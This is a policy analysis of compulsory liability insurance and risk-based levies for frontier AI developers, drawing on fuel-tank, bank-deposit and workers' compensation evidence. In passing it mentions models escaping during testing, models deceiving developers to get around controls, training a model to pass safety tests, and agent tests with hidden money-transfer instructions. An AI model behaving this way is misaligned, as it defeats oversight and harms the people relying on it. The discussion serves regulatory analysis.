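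Under the narrow mandate, insurers would have far more money at stake on each customer. Insurers told Trout that policies with limits above about $100 million already get a disproportionate share of their attention. With a $2 billion limit, waiting for claims would be too dangerous, so the insurer would have to work out in advance how an accident might happen and how to prevent it.

Developers would have difficulty finding insurers to sell the required cover, since Trout expects few to offer much more than $500 million. The state could set up a joint underwriting association, which makes insurers share a risk that none of them wants to take alone. Trout prefers a mutual, an insurer that the developers would own together, like the one nuclear operators formed, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. Trout suggests that lawmakers encourage a mutual and threaten to create the association if the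 developers don't cooperate.

Insurers mentioned premiums of 6% to 10% of the limit to Trout for much smaller policies. At those rates, $2 billion of cover would cost each developer $120 million to $200 million a year. A mutual should be cheaper, because it returns any surplus to its members. It would also give each developer a reason to find out beforehand how carefully the others work. If one of six equal members caused a $2 billion loss and all six shared it, the five that did nothing wrong would each pay about $333 million.

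A mutual would be harder to make work among AI developers than among nuclear companies. American electricity companies mostly served separate areas, while frontier developers compete for the same customers. Trout suggests developers could lend the mutual their engineers, as nuclear companies do, but an engineer from one developer might then see a rival's unreleased model. The members might also agree on safety rules that all of them already met. A strict financial rating would help stop them from charging themselves too little, but it would not make them choose demanding safety rules.

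### Why ban captives?

A rich developer could meet a $2 billion requirement easily by putting that sum into a captive.

Some economists favour requiring risky firms to hold a minimum amount of assets instead of buying insurance. This would solve part of the judgment-proof problem, because the money would be there when victims needed it and an AI developer would know it could lose it. Trout reports that theory doesn't clearly favour either approach. Requiring assets may work better when a firm mainly controls how likely an accident is, and insurance may work better when it mainly controls how bad the accident will be.

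The case for banning captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they insure, depends on Trout's view that overconfidence, competition and neglected research matter more than a lack of assets. An overconfident developer's captive would accept its parent's estimate of the risk, and it could tolerate a lower financial rating because it has no other customers to lose. If the main danger is instead that some developers can't pay, a well-funded captive would do nearly as well as an outside insurer.

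Trout also argues that if Microsoft and Google could insure themselves, an insurer would be left with only the smaller developers, who would find cover even harder to buy.

### An insurer prices only what its customer owes

Everything so far assumes that developers must pay for the harm they cause. Weil and Arnold point out that if the law doesn't hold developers liable, their insurers owe nothing either, and premiums stop reflecting the risk.

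The incentive to take precautions also weakens when victims seldom win compensation, just as it does without insurance. In the earlier example, a fully insured developer would choose thorough precautions only if victims won more than half the time, even if its insurer could see which precautions it took.

A legislature could pass a demanding insurance law and cancel its effect by protecting developers from lawsuits. California's SB 813, which failed in 2026, would have given developers such protection in return for certification. Weaknesses in existing law can have the same effect.

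### What developers owe in December 2026

Consumers who suffer physical injury have the clearest claims, especially in Europe. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. It makes manufacturers pay for injuries and certain other losses caused by defects, even if they were careful. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm. But the directive does not cover purely financial losses or damage to property used only for work. An insurer covering liability under the directive would have to pay for a patient injured by a defective medical chatbot, but not for a company whose systems an AI agent broke into.

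Claims outside the directive depend mostly on national law. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help victims with fault-based claims. It withdrew the proposal in February 2025, citing a lack of agreement, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie.

American courts have begun to treat some AI systems as products too. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* describes *Garcia v. Character.AI*, in which a court allowed a product liability claim over a chatbot that had allegedly contributed to a minor's suicide. The AI LEAD Act, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin, would classify AI systems as products nationwide, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, a statement from Hawley's office. Under the bill, a business deploying an AI system could ask to be dismissed from a case if the developer was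 available and solvent, the law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes in *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). Victims would then rely on the developer's ability to pay, which compulsory insurance would help to guarantee.

People and companies that never chose to use the AI are in a weaker position. The Trump administration has embraced liability as an alternative to new safety rules. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks think existing law would work better than new regulation. On October 9 the president's AI task force warned companies to disclose incidents immediately and remedy the harm. But legal experts told Eastland that existing law may not be strong enough, and few precedents show whether the developer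 or the user should pay when an agent causes damage.

An insurer can't easily price a developer's liability if nobody knows what the developer is liable for. Trout notes that American liability insurance virtually collapsed in the 1970s and 1980s, and that researchers concluded from this that insurers need the law to be stable, or at least to change predictably. A bill that settled what developers are liable for could therefore make cover easier to buy, even if it made them liable for more.

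Two proposals from October 2026 deal directly with agents. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, describes a bill from Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy that would make developers and operators of agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. The CLAIM Act fits the case for compulsory insurance well, because third parties have no contract with the developer and no way to avoid the risk.

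Congress could also narrow what developers owe. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a draft from Senate negotiators would give AI firms a legal duty of care but override state AI laws. The effect on premiums would depend on whether the bill still allowed ordinary state lawsuits.

The most ambitious proposal for catastrophes is a model bill for state legislatures, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*. The institute, an advocacy group, would make developers strictly liable when a frontier model causes any of the following:

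- at least 100 deaths
- serious injury or illness in at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion of property damage within twelve months

Compulsory insurance would apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer could not defend itself by saying that the AI had acted on its own.

The bill does not require insurance, but it would give insurers something clearer to price than existing law does. It includes a list of catastrophes, which Trout's narrow mandate needs. Some of the bill's other terms would make insurance harder to design.

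The bill would count deaths from separate incidents together if one developer's models caused them within a year, so 100 deaths of individual chatbot users could qualify as a catastrophe. Insurers often set a separate limit for each incident, so a mandate would have to say how those limits apply to the combined deaths. The bill would also let a victim collect the whole sum from any one of several developers that contributed to a model. Suppose one company trains a model, another modifies it and goes bankrupt, and the modified version causes $3 billion of damage. The first company might have to pay all of it, so its insurer would have to consider how carefully other companies behave.

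The mandate would also need to require cover that lasted as long as the liability. A developer that releases a model's weights would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes over the next five years, and victims would have six years to sue after discovering the injury. Many liability policies pay only for claims that arrive while the policy is in force, so a developer could buy cover in the year of the release, drop it later and be uninsured when the claims came in. Insurers would be reluctant to sell such long cover, because asbestos claims arrived decades after they had collected the premiums.

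### Would insurers reduce harm or fight claims?

A liability insurer can save money by preventing accidents or by defeating the lawsuits that follow. In cyber insurance, some lawyers kept investigators' findings out of writing to make lawsuits easier to defeat. Trout also cites research by Talesh, which found that employers' insurers focused on avoiding discrimination lawsuits rather than discrimination itself.

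Insurers have more reason to argue about care instead of preventing accidents under negligence, because a careless developer can avoid paying if the victim can't prove carelessness. Courts also tend to judge care by comparing a firm with the rest of its industry. A single insurer covering every frontier developer might therefore prefer modest safety standards, since a higher standard would make more of its customers look careless. Trout thinks strict liability would reduce both problems. When a developer has to pay however careful it was, its insurer gains less from arguing about care and more from preventing the accident.

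Even with strict liability, the insurer under the Future of Life Institute's bill could dispute whether the model caused a power cut, or whether the 100th death should be counted. With $2 billion at stake, it would spend heavily on these disputes. But they would be about what happened, so they wouldn't give anyone a reason to keep safety standards low.

Insurers might also lobby for laws that reduce what developers owe. Trout replies that lawyers for injured people lobby in the other direction, and that a study of earlier American laws limiting lawsuits found surprisingly little sign of insurers' influence. That is only partly reassuring, because some of the richest companies in the world would own a mutual insurer and would want the same laws it did.

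### Paying twice for the same injury

Mark Geistfeld, a scholar of tort law, objects to strict liability for most AI harms in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, which the law professor Christopher Robinette summarised on his blog. Many victims already have their own insurance, such as health insurance. If developers' insurers pay for the same injuries, people pay for cover twice, through their own premiums and through higher product prices. Strict liability could therefore leave people worse off even if it made AI somewhat safer.

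Suppose a chatbot's mistake puts someone in hospital and their health insurer pays the $50,000 bill. A successful lawsuit moves the bill to the developer's insurer. If legal and administrative costs equal the amount moved, as the estimates Shavell reports suggest, society has spent another $50,000 and the victim has gained little. Strict liability would have to prevent about one such injury for every one it compensated to cover that cost.

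This is a strong objection to a broad mandate, because health insurance already covers small injuries to customers. It is weaker against a narrow mandate, since many victims of a catastrophe would not be the developer's customers and so would not be paying for its insurance through higher prices. Their own policies might not cover their losses, because insurers commonly exclude failures of critical infrastructure and are now adding exclusions for AI.

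### Would private rules replace public ones?

If insurers inspect AI developers, legislators may see less need for a public agency that can do so. Trout acknowledges this danger. But private rules can also lead to public ones, as they did when car insurers supported the airbag, and the threat of regulation can keep private inspectors honest.

Weil says one attraction of his proposal is that the government would not need to understand AI. It would set the minimum cover and check that insurers were solvent, and the insurers would judge the models. But a government that relied on this arrangement for ten years might have nobody able to tell whether the insurers were judging the models well.

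The government would also have to handle the worst risks itself. Weil acknowledges that an insurer has no more at stake in an extreme catastrophe than an ordinary auditor, because the damage would exceed what the insurer could pay. The insurer is then judgment-proof, like the developer with $1 billion. Weil expects insurance to reduce these risks indirectly, because the security and monitoring that prevent ordinary accidents also make disasters less likely. In a July 2026 breach involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, for instance, the failures were weakened safeguards and poor containment, which could also lead to much greater harm.

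That argument is plausible for theft, escapes and hacking, where small and large failures can start in the same way. It is weaker for dangers that cause no small accidents first, because insurers would have no earlier claims to learn from and little reason to investigate. Weil would therefore keep public oversight of extreme risks, require insurers to disclose their risk assessments and make them liable for false ones.

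## Do risk-based charges prevent more harm than flat fees?

AI insurance is too new for anyone to have measured whether risk-based charges make developers safer. But banks, employers and fuel tank owners have moved from flat charges to risk-based ones, and researchers have studied the effects. Two large American cleanup funds still rely on flat taxes, so researchers can use them to study what deters polluters when the charge does not.

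### Leaking fuel tanks

Filling stations store fuel in underground tanks, and old steel ones rust and leak into the groundwater. Federal rules issued in 1988 made owners show that they could pay for a leak, either by buying at least $1 million of private insurance or by joining a state fund. Many owners could not have paid on their own, because one bad leak could cost more than a small station would ever earn. Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011) argue in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* that fines do not solve this problem, because a small firm can escape them by declaring bankruptcy, and that firms also ignore safety mandates.

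Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up similar funds in 1988 or 1989. Tank owners in such funds typically paid $100 a year per tank, and a fuel tax of about one cent a gallon covered most of the cost. The fee was the same for a new fibreglass tank and a rusting steel one. By the mid-1990s, claims had made the Michigan and Illinois funds insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund open. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and tank owners there had to buy private insurance from July 1995.

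Private insurers based their prices on each tank. Zurich's base premium in 2004 ranged from $185 a year for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled one more than 35 years old. A past leak added 10% to 20%. Of three insurers, one refused to cover a bare-steel system from 1975, and the other two charged more than four times their price for a new system.

These differences were large enough to affect an owner's decisions. The owner of a station with three 25-year-old single-walled tanks would save about $3,300 in premiums by replacing them this year instead of next, while spending the money a year early would cost about $2,700. Under a state fund, the owner would bear the same cost and save nothing.

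Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, compared leaks in the three states from 1990 to 2003, leaving out 1995 because Michigan switched halfway through that year.

| | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1990–94 | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Michigan** (private insurance from July 1995) | 6.51 | 2.56 | 60.6% |
| **Illinois** (kept its fund) | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46.2% |
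| **Indiana** (kept its fund) | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49.0% |

Leaks fell everywhere, partly because federal rules required owners to upgrade or close old tanks by the end of 1998. Michigan's leak rate fell by 1.53 more leaks per 100 sites than Illinois's, a difference equal to 23% of Michigan's starting rate. Over eight years, this comes to about 3,200 fewer leaks, which saves about $400 million at $125,000 per cleanup.

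Almost the same share of stations closed in Michigan and Illinois, but the stations that closed in Michigan were more likely to leak. This accounted for about half of Michigan's extra reduction in leaks. The other half came from stations that stayed open throughout. These cut their number of tanks by 16%, while the number at similar stations in Illinois and Indiana hardly changed. The insurance premiums therefore seem to have affected both care and activity.

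This is the best evidence that risk-based charges prevent harm, partly because it avoids adverse selection. Where state funds existed, they were so cheap that nearly every owner used them, careful or careless. Still, there are several reasons to doubt the exact size of the effect.

Michigan started with older tanks and more leaks, so it had more room to improve. If its leak rate had fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's, it would have ended at about 3.5 leaks per 100 sites instead of 2.56. This comparison implies that the switch prevented about 2,000 leaks, or about 1,600 if Indiana is used instead. The effect is still large, but it is half to two-thirds of the headline figure.

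Owners with private insurance also had a reason to hide leaks, since reporting one raised their premium. Yin and colleagues doubt that many did, because the fine for not reporting was $11,000 a day, Michigan inspected 30% to 40% of its sites each year, and an owner who closed a tank had to have the ground tested. But they had no hard data on unreported leaks.

The timing of leak reports may also have skewed the comparison. Michigan's legislature voted in 1994 to close the fund, which gave owners a reason to look for old leaks while the state would still pay. Any rush to report them that year would make the earlier period look worse and the later one look better. North Carolina's environmental regulator, DEQ, notes that owners often discover leaks when they upgrade their tanks, so a leak may enter the count years after it began. This could have distorted the figures in either direction, depending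 on when owners in each state upgraded.

Michigan was the only state in the comparison that switched, so something else about Michigan could explain part of the result. Yin and colleagues call for replication, and by 2007 nine more states had closed their funds to new claims.

Michigan also changed more than the price, because private insurers could refuse to cover a dangerous tank, whereas state funds struggled to turn anyone away. A federal official told Yin and colleagues that states did not always use their power to withhold payment from owners who broke the safety rules. Owners and legislators saw payment as an entitlement, and refusing it would have left leaked fuel in the ground. An AI compensation fund would have the same difficulty punishing a careless developer by refusing to pay the developer's victims.

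### Bank failures

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) repays depositors when an American bank fails, using premiums it collects from banks. For nearly 60 years every bank paid the same rate, initially about 8.3 cents per $100 of deposits. A bank could therefore take extra risks at the other banks' expense. After many failures in the 1980s, Congress told the FDIC to charge according to risk, and it began doing so in 1993.

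*A History of Risk-Based Premiums at the FDIC* (Garnett, Henry and colleagues, 2020) describes the FDIC's first risk-based system, which sorted banks into nine groups using two measures. One was capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses first. The other was mainly government examiners' confidential rating of things such as a bank's loans, management and earnings. Banks in the safest group paid 23 cents a year per $100 of deposits, and those in the riskiest paid 31 cents. For a bank with $1 billion of deposits, that was $2.3 million or $3.1 million a year.

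The FDIC knew the gap between its rates for safe and risky banks was probably too small to reflect the difference in risk. It had to rebuild its fund, which meant charging the safest group a lot because most banks were in it. It also worried that much higher rates for weak banks would push them into failure. A private insurer can refuse a bad customer, but the FDIC was the only deposit insurer these banks had.

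A few years later, the reward for safety almost disappeared because the law did not let the FDIC charge well-capitalised, highly rated banks once its fund reached a certain size. For almost ten years, more than 95% of banks paid nothing, so most could take somewhat more risk without paying for it. Congress removed the restriction in 2006. An AI levy that stopped when its fund reached a set size would have the same flaw.

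The FDIC's current formulas use more information. For established small banks, FDIC's *Assessments* (2016) introduced a statistical model that uses financial ratios and examiners' ratings to estimate the probability of failure within three years. One input is an index of the bank's loans, based on the rate at which small banks wrote off each type of loan between 2001 and 2014 (rule text published by CustomsMobile). Large banks get a scorecard with one score for performance and another for how severe the loss would be if they failed. Examiners' ratings count for 30% of the performance score, according to LegalFix's *Section 327.16*.

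A worked example that the FDIC published in 2008 shows how much each input affected a bank's rate. High profits cut the rate by 0.82 cents per $100 of deposits, and examiners' ratings added 0.77 cents. With the other inputs and a 3-cent adjustment, the rate came to 5.13 cents. If the average rating had been one full grade worse, the rate would have risen by 0.53 cents. A bank with $1 billion of deposits would then have paid about $53,000 more a year, which is a weak reason to change its lending.

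Even so, banks do respond to the premiums they pay. *Insurance Pricing, Distortions, and Moral Hazard* found that risk-based pricing reduced moral hazard, using a quasi-experiment, in which outside circumstances separate firms somewhat as a random trial would. But banks facing higher premiums also replaced deposits with loans from the Federal Home Loan Banks, a system of government-sponsored lenders, which does not by itself make the banks' own loans safer.

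*Deposit Insurance Premiums and Arbitrage (2019)* found a similar side effect at banks with assets between $100 million and $5 billion. Higher premiums made them hold less in reserve and lend more to other banks overnight. An AI developer might similarly respond to a levy on computing power by moving its training somewhere the levy does not apply.

Raising premiums during a crisis can also do harm by slowing bank lending. A study of the 2008–2009 crisis by FDIC researchers found that banks' lending growth fell by 1.6% in the quarter after premiums rose by 7 cents per $100, according to Orrick's *FDIC examines effects of insurance premiums on bank lending* (2022). At banks with less than $100 million in assets, it fell by 2%.

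It is much harder to tell whether risk-based premiums prevented bank failures. Failures come in waves, and all insured banks switched to the new system in 1993, which left no banks on the old system for comparison. *Risk-Shifting Behavior at Commercial Banks* describes the evidence on whether insured banks pass their risks to the FDIC as mixed. The case for the premiums therefore depends more on changes in banks' behaviour than on the number of failures prevented.

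### Injuries at work

Workers' compensation insurance pays for injuries on the job, and workers don't have to prove that their employer was careless. Insurers adjust larger employers' premiums based on their claims records, which is called experience rating. In California, an employer with a typical record for its industry has a rating of 100%, and one with a worse record has a higher rating and pays more.

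In a 2023 study, WCIRB, the California bureau that runs this system, found that three years after employers received their first rating, their claims had become 17% less frequent relative to unrated employers of similar size and industry. When an employer's rating rose from below 100% to above it, its chance of having any claim fell by 5% more by the third year than that of other rated employers, and by 8% more if it was medium-sized.

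The 17% figure is the more convincing of the two. An employer whose rating has just risen has usually had a few unlucky years as well as a dangerous workplace, so its claims would probably have fallen somewhat anyway. Both figures also measure claims, which can fall even when injuries do not.

Suppose an employer pays $200,000 a year in premiums, and one serious claim would raise that by 15% for three years. The employer would save $90,000 by preventing the injury, but it would save the same amount by persuading the injured worker not to claim, which may cost much less than a safer machine.

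Some Canadian evidence suggests that employers respond partly in this way. Ontario greatly strengthened experience rating in 2004. *Financial incentives of experience rating in workers' compensation* followed 21,558 firms there from 1998 to 2007 and found that claims fell on several measures, though they were already falling. Some kinds of claim responded in some periods while others did not, which suggested firms may have been managing claims and costs as well as preventing injuries.

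The Institute for Work & Health, a Canadian research organisation, reports that claims fell more in Ontario than in British Columbia, which has a differently designed system, but that the reductions lasted longer in British Columbia. British Columbia's compensation agency later paid for a study of how often people suppress claims there, and Manitoba has taken steps against the practice.

*Workers' Compensation Insurance, Experience-Rating, and Occupational Injuries*, an older American study, used a different test on data from 25 manufacturing industries from 1972 to 1979. More generous benefits might lead to more injuries, or more reported ones, but this should happen less at firms whose premiums reflect their claims. The study relied on larger firms being more strongly experience-rated, meaning that their premiums depended more on their own claims. The data supported the idea when the study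 counted all injuries, but less strongly on another measure.

The studies suggest that experience rating prevents some injuries and leads employers to hide others, but they don't establish how many of each. Fuel-tank insurance was less exposed to this problem because most of the price depended on the age and construction of the tank, which an owner couldn't easily misreport. An AI developer could hide failures more easily than an employer can hide injuries, because the logs of those failures are usually on its own servers and the people harmed may not know what caused the harm.

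### Oil spills and toxic waste

The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund pays for the federal response to oil spills and compensates some of the people they harm. Most of its money has come from a flat tax on each barrel of crude oil and imported petroleum product. The tax rose from 5 cents a barrel in 1990 to 9 cents in 2017 (Congressional Research Service, *The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Tax*, 2025). Congress let it lapse from the end of 1994 until 2006, and again for all of 2019. It expired a third time on 31 December 2025 (IRS, *Section 4611 Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Financing Rate Expiration*, 2026) and had not returned by June 2026, according to The Tax Adviser.

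Argus Media's *US Congress allows oil spill tax to expire* reported that the lapse at the start of 2019 cost more than $1.5 million a day in lost tax. But the fund can survive a lapse, because its balance grew from $485 million in 2006 to $9.6 billion in 2024. Interest alone brought in $362 million in 2024, more than the fund has recently spent in a year.

Like any flat levy, the tax gives nobody a reason to prevent a spill. The incentive comes from liability, because companies responsible for a spill owe the costs of cleanup, damage to nature and certain economic losses, with few defences. The government can recover what the fund has spent from them. The law caps this liability only under certain conditions.

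BP and other responsible companies paid about $67 billion for the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster, equal to roughly 120 years of the tax at $1.5 million a day. At the time, the fund could spend no more than $1 billion on one incident (the limit is now $1.5 billion). It did not have to cover the difference because the companies were easy to identify and could pay. If a small company had caused the same spill, the fund would have reached its limit almost immediately.

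Superfund, which Congress created in 1980, pays to clean up sites contaminated with hazardous substances when the companies responsible no longer exist or can't afford to. *The Hazardous Substance Superfund Trust Fund* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) describes its three original taxes. Oil companies paid 9.7 cents a barrel in the last years of the tax, and chemical companies paid between 22 cents and $4.87 a ton on 42 basic chemicals. From 1986, large corporations also paid a small tax on income, even if they had never handled a hazardous substance.

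All three taxes expired at the end of 1995, and by 2003 the fund had spent the money they raised. General taxpayers then covered most of the cost. The chemical tax returned in July 2022 at double the old rates, raising the tax on chlorine, for example, from $2.70 to $5.40 a ton, according to the EPA (2025), the federal environmental agency that runs Superfund. The oil tax returned in 2023 and is 18 cents a barrel in 2026. Republicans have already introduced a bill to repeal it, according to E&E News' *Republicans revive quest to repeal Superfund oil tax*.

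The new taxes have raised less than the government expected. Officials first forecast about $2.5 billion for the 2024 financial year and later cut the estimate to about $1.2 billion. They forecast nearly $2.2 billion for 2025, but the quarterly receipts in OpenOMB's *Hazardous Substance Superfund* add up to $1.6 billion. These taxes apply to products that companies have sold for decades, so revenue forecasts for an AI levy could be even less accurate.

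The tax rate varies by chemical, but not by how safely a company handles it. A careful company therefore pays for the carelessness of others, and if it does pollute a site, it may pay both the tax and the cleanup bill. Supporters reply that the taxes collect money from companies that might pollute in the future while those companies can still pay.

Here too, liability provides the deterrent, because the law makes polluters responsible for cleaning up. This deters only companies that expect to still exist when someone finds the waste. The law also came too late to prevent dumping before 1980.

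Governments have also had trouble matching who pays into a fund with what it covers. The oil spill fund can pay to clean up any kind of oil, but since 2011 the tax authorities have treated crude made from oil sands as exempt from the tax. A levy on AI developers could have a similar gap if it applied only to large training runs but the fund also compensated victims of small models.

### How AI developers compare

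Four conditions helped insurers and governments charge by risk: many payers, safeguards that an outsider could check, frequent losses and causes that investigators could trace. These conditions hold only partly for frontier AI developers.

| | Fuel-tank owners | Banks | Employers | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Number of payers** | About 25,000 active sites in Michigan in 1990 | Thousands | Very many | Perhaps a dozen |
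| **What an outsider can check** | Age, material and construction of the tank | Capital, loans and management | Past claims | Test results, security and monitoring, all changing quickly |
| **How often losses happen** | 6.5 leaks per 100 sites a year before the switch | Rarely, then in waves | Often | Small losses often, catastrophes almost never |
| **Who caused the loss** | The site with the leak | The bank that failed | The worker's employer | Clear for a named chatbot, often unknown for fraud |

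An insurer with thousands of payers can learn which features predict losses by comparing payers that had losses with those that didn't. A dozen frontier developers are too few for this, but enough businesses use AI agents to make it possible. Risk-based charges will therefore probably work sooner for those businesses than for frontier developers.

Risk-based charges are possible even with few payers, since part of each nuclear plant's premium depends on engineers' inspections. But this works only if what they inspect is stable, and AI safeguards can go out of date within months. A double-walled tank, by contrast, came with a 30-year guarantee against corrosion, so an insurer could offer a discount for it and be confident that the discount would still be justified ten years later.

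Banks are a better comparison, because a bank can change its loans quickly and has reasons to make them look safer than they are. The FDIC therefore relies on examiners who talk to the banks regularly and see information that is not public. An insurer or agency charging AI developers by risk would need similar access. Some of the checking could be continuous, as with the telematics that Trout and colleagues describe, in which sensors and live data feeds let an insurer adjust its price to a customer's behavior.

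The FDIC also worked around the shortage of losses by basing the weights in its 2008 formula on how often examiners downgraded banks with similar finances in the following year. Downgrades are more common than failures. Failed safety tests and minor security breaches might serve the same purpose for AI. But hundreds of banks have failed since 2008, and the FDIC used that experience to revise its formulas. Nobody knows yet which minor AI failures, if any, predict a catastrophe.

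AI harms differ most in how easily their cause can be traced. Liability can deter the developer of a named chatbot much as it deters oil companies. Trout finds that insurance also works better when the law makes a single party liable. Such a rule would spare victims a dispute over whether the developer or the business using the model should pay. But it does not help victims of voice-cloning fraud who can't tell whose model was used. Insurers can't add these victims' losses to any developer's record, so a charge based on past claims would not reflect them.

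## How could a levy on AI developers be set so that it follows risk?

When a voice-cloning fraud cannot be traced, an insurer cannot add it to any developer's record, but a state can still charge developers for the risk of such frauds. The textbook rule, from the economist Arthur Pigou, is that anyone whose activity endangers others should pay a charge equal to the expected harm.

Such a charge can also reach developers that could never pay for a disaster, because, as Shavell notes, they can often still afford a tax on the expected harm. A developer with $1 billion and a 1% yearly chance of causing a $10 billion accident can pay a levy of $100 million a year, even though the accident would bankrupt it. But the levy makes that developer safer only if taking more care reduces the charge.

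### A fee for activity and a fee for danger

Suppose a developer makes n releases a year, which together earn it b(n), and spends x on safety for each one. The expected harm to other people from each release is h(x), which falls as x rises. The net benefit to society is:

b(n) − n × [x + h(x)]

If the state charges a flat fee t for each release, the developer's profit is:

b(n) − n × [x + t]

A flat fee t per release does not depend on safety spending x, so that spending only lowers the developer's profit, and the developer spends nothing on safety. The fee only makes the developer drop releases that would earn less than t. If the state can verify x, it can instead charge a fee t(x) equal to the expected harm h(x). The developer's profit then equals the net benefit to society, so the developer chooses both the right number of releases and the right amount of care.

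For example, suppose the developer has 12 possible releases. The best would earn $12 million, the next $11 million, and so on down to $1 million. Each has an expected harm of $8 million, or $3 million if the developer spends $2 million on safety.

| | No levy | Flat levy of $8 million | Levy of $8 million, or $3 million with verified care |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Safety spending per release** | $0 | $0 | $2 million |
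| **Releases** | 12 | 4 | 7 |
| **Total expected harm** | $96 million | $32 million | $21 million |
| **Net benefit to society** | −$18 million | $10 million | $28 million |

The flat levy prevents two-thirds of the harm by stopping eight releases. The levy that follows care prevents more harm and stops only five releases. But it raises $21 million instead of $32 million, which matters if the state wants to spend the revenue.

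The fee can be lower where lawsuits already make the developer pay for some of the harm. Either way, the state has to be able to observe the developer's precautions. Shavell's model assumes that it cannot, because precautions may be expensive to verify or the firm may choose them after paying the tax. Shavell (2011), in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability as a Solution*, suggests that such difficulties help explain why governments use corrective taxes mainly for pollution.

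### What could the state measure?

Since nobody can observe a developer's expected harm, the state has to charge for something that stands in for it.

| Basis for the levy | Ease of measurement | Link to harm | How a developer could pay less without being safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Training compute** | Easy, even before training | Loose | Train abroad or stay just under a threshold |
| **Revenue** | Easy, unless AI is one product among many | Follows the size of the business more than its danger | Book AI income under other products |
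| **Usage** | Fairly easy for paid services | Good for small, frequent losses and poor for catastrophes | Change how it counts usage |
| **Number of users** | Fairly easy for consumer chatbots | Good for injuries to chatbot users and poor for fraud | Sell through resellers, each with one account |
| **Incident record** | Hard, because the developer holds the evidence | Good for frequent harms and poor for rare ones | Stop looking for incidents or stop reporting them |
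| **Safety-test results** | Hard, because testers need access and good tests | Potentially the closest to care | Train the model to pass the test |

Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), it is by far the most common threshold in AI policy. There are accepted ways to measure it, developers can estimate it in advance, and operators of computing facilities can check it. But compute is a weak guide to risk. Different kinds of model need vastly different amounts, so a voice-cloning model could enable a lot of fraud and still owe very little under a levy based on compute. Compute also doesn't reflect how widely people use a model.

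Better algorithms let developers do more with the same compute, so any fixed threshold goes out of date. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, would correct for this by charging for "effective compute", the number of operations multiplied by an efficiency factor that a government agency estimates. If a new method halved the compute needed, 5 × 10²⁵ operations would count as 10²⁶.

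Even with the correction, the charge would not reward developers for taking care. Trout points out that the American government once charged nuclear operators for indemnity by multiplying each plant's maximum power by a fixed number. An operator could lower that fee only by designing a smaller plant. A compute levy could discourage care, because safety training also uses compute. Faivre and Cen warn that taxing every kind of training could discourage companies from doing useful further training on models they get from others.

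Revenue is a better base for a levy than profit. A tax on profits would currently miss three of the most important developers, because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are unprofitable and pay no federal corporate income tax (Ramzanali 2026, *34 Ways to Tax AI*). A revenue levy would reach them, but it would charge nothing for a dangerous model that its developer gives away. Companies might also relabel AI products as ordinary software or split into several firms to avoid it. Faivre and Cen suggest taxing whatever a company markets as AI, which would at least make it expensive to market ordinary software as AI.

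Usage usually means tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a surcharge on tokens at the point of sale. Auditors would first check a company's token counts from outside, and could later look inside its systems. Tokens are a reasonable measure of activity, but the surcharge would be the same for a thousand tokens of poetry as for a thousand tokens of instructions to a bank's payment system. Developers also decide how much text each token holds, so they could reduce the surcharge by making tokens longer. A surcharge at the point of sale would also miss a model that escapes during testing, before any of its tokens are sold.

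An incident record needs a law that makes developers report incidents. New York's amended RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is a start. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and model thefts or losses of control that kill or injure someone. It also covers some cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls, even if nobody is hurt. Frauds and unauthorised purchases would mostly not count, so most developers might have nothing to report in a typical year.

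Tying a levy to these reports could also lead developers to report less honestly. New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first failure to report and $3 million for each later one. If reporting an incident would raise its levy by $10 million, a developer would save money by hiding the incident and paying the fine. Employers seem to respond to experience rating partly by hiding incidents.

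Of the six bases, only test results can improve before anyone is hurt and without the developer shrinking its business. Faivre and Cen add that regulators would have to choose the tests carefully and keep updating them. A test also measures only how often a system fails, and the same failure rate does more damage in a system with more users. A sensible levy would therefore multiply a measure of activity, such as revenue or usage, by a levy rate based on test results. The FDIC similarly multiplies a measure of a bank's size by a rate that reflects its risk.

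### Two developers with the same revenue

Suppose developers A and B each earn $10 billion a year from AI agents. Independent testers give each company's agents 1,000 simulated jobs containing traps, such as hidden instructions to send money to a stranger. A's agents do something harmful in 2% of the jobs and B's in 10%.

A flat levy of 0.5% of revenue charges developers with $10 billion in revenue $50 million each. A tiered levy could charge 0.2% of revenue for a failure rate below 3%, 0.5% for a rate from 3% to 8%, and 0.8% for anything higher. One of these developers, B, is considering a safety programme that would cost $25 million a year and cut its failure rate to 5%.

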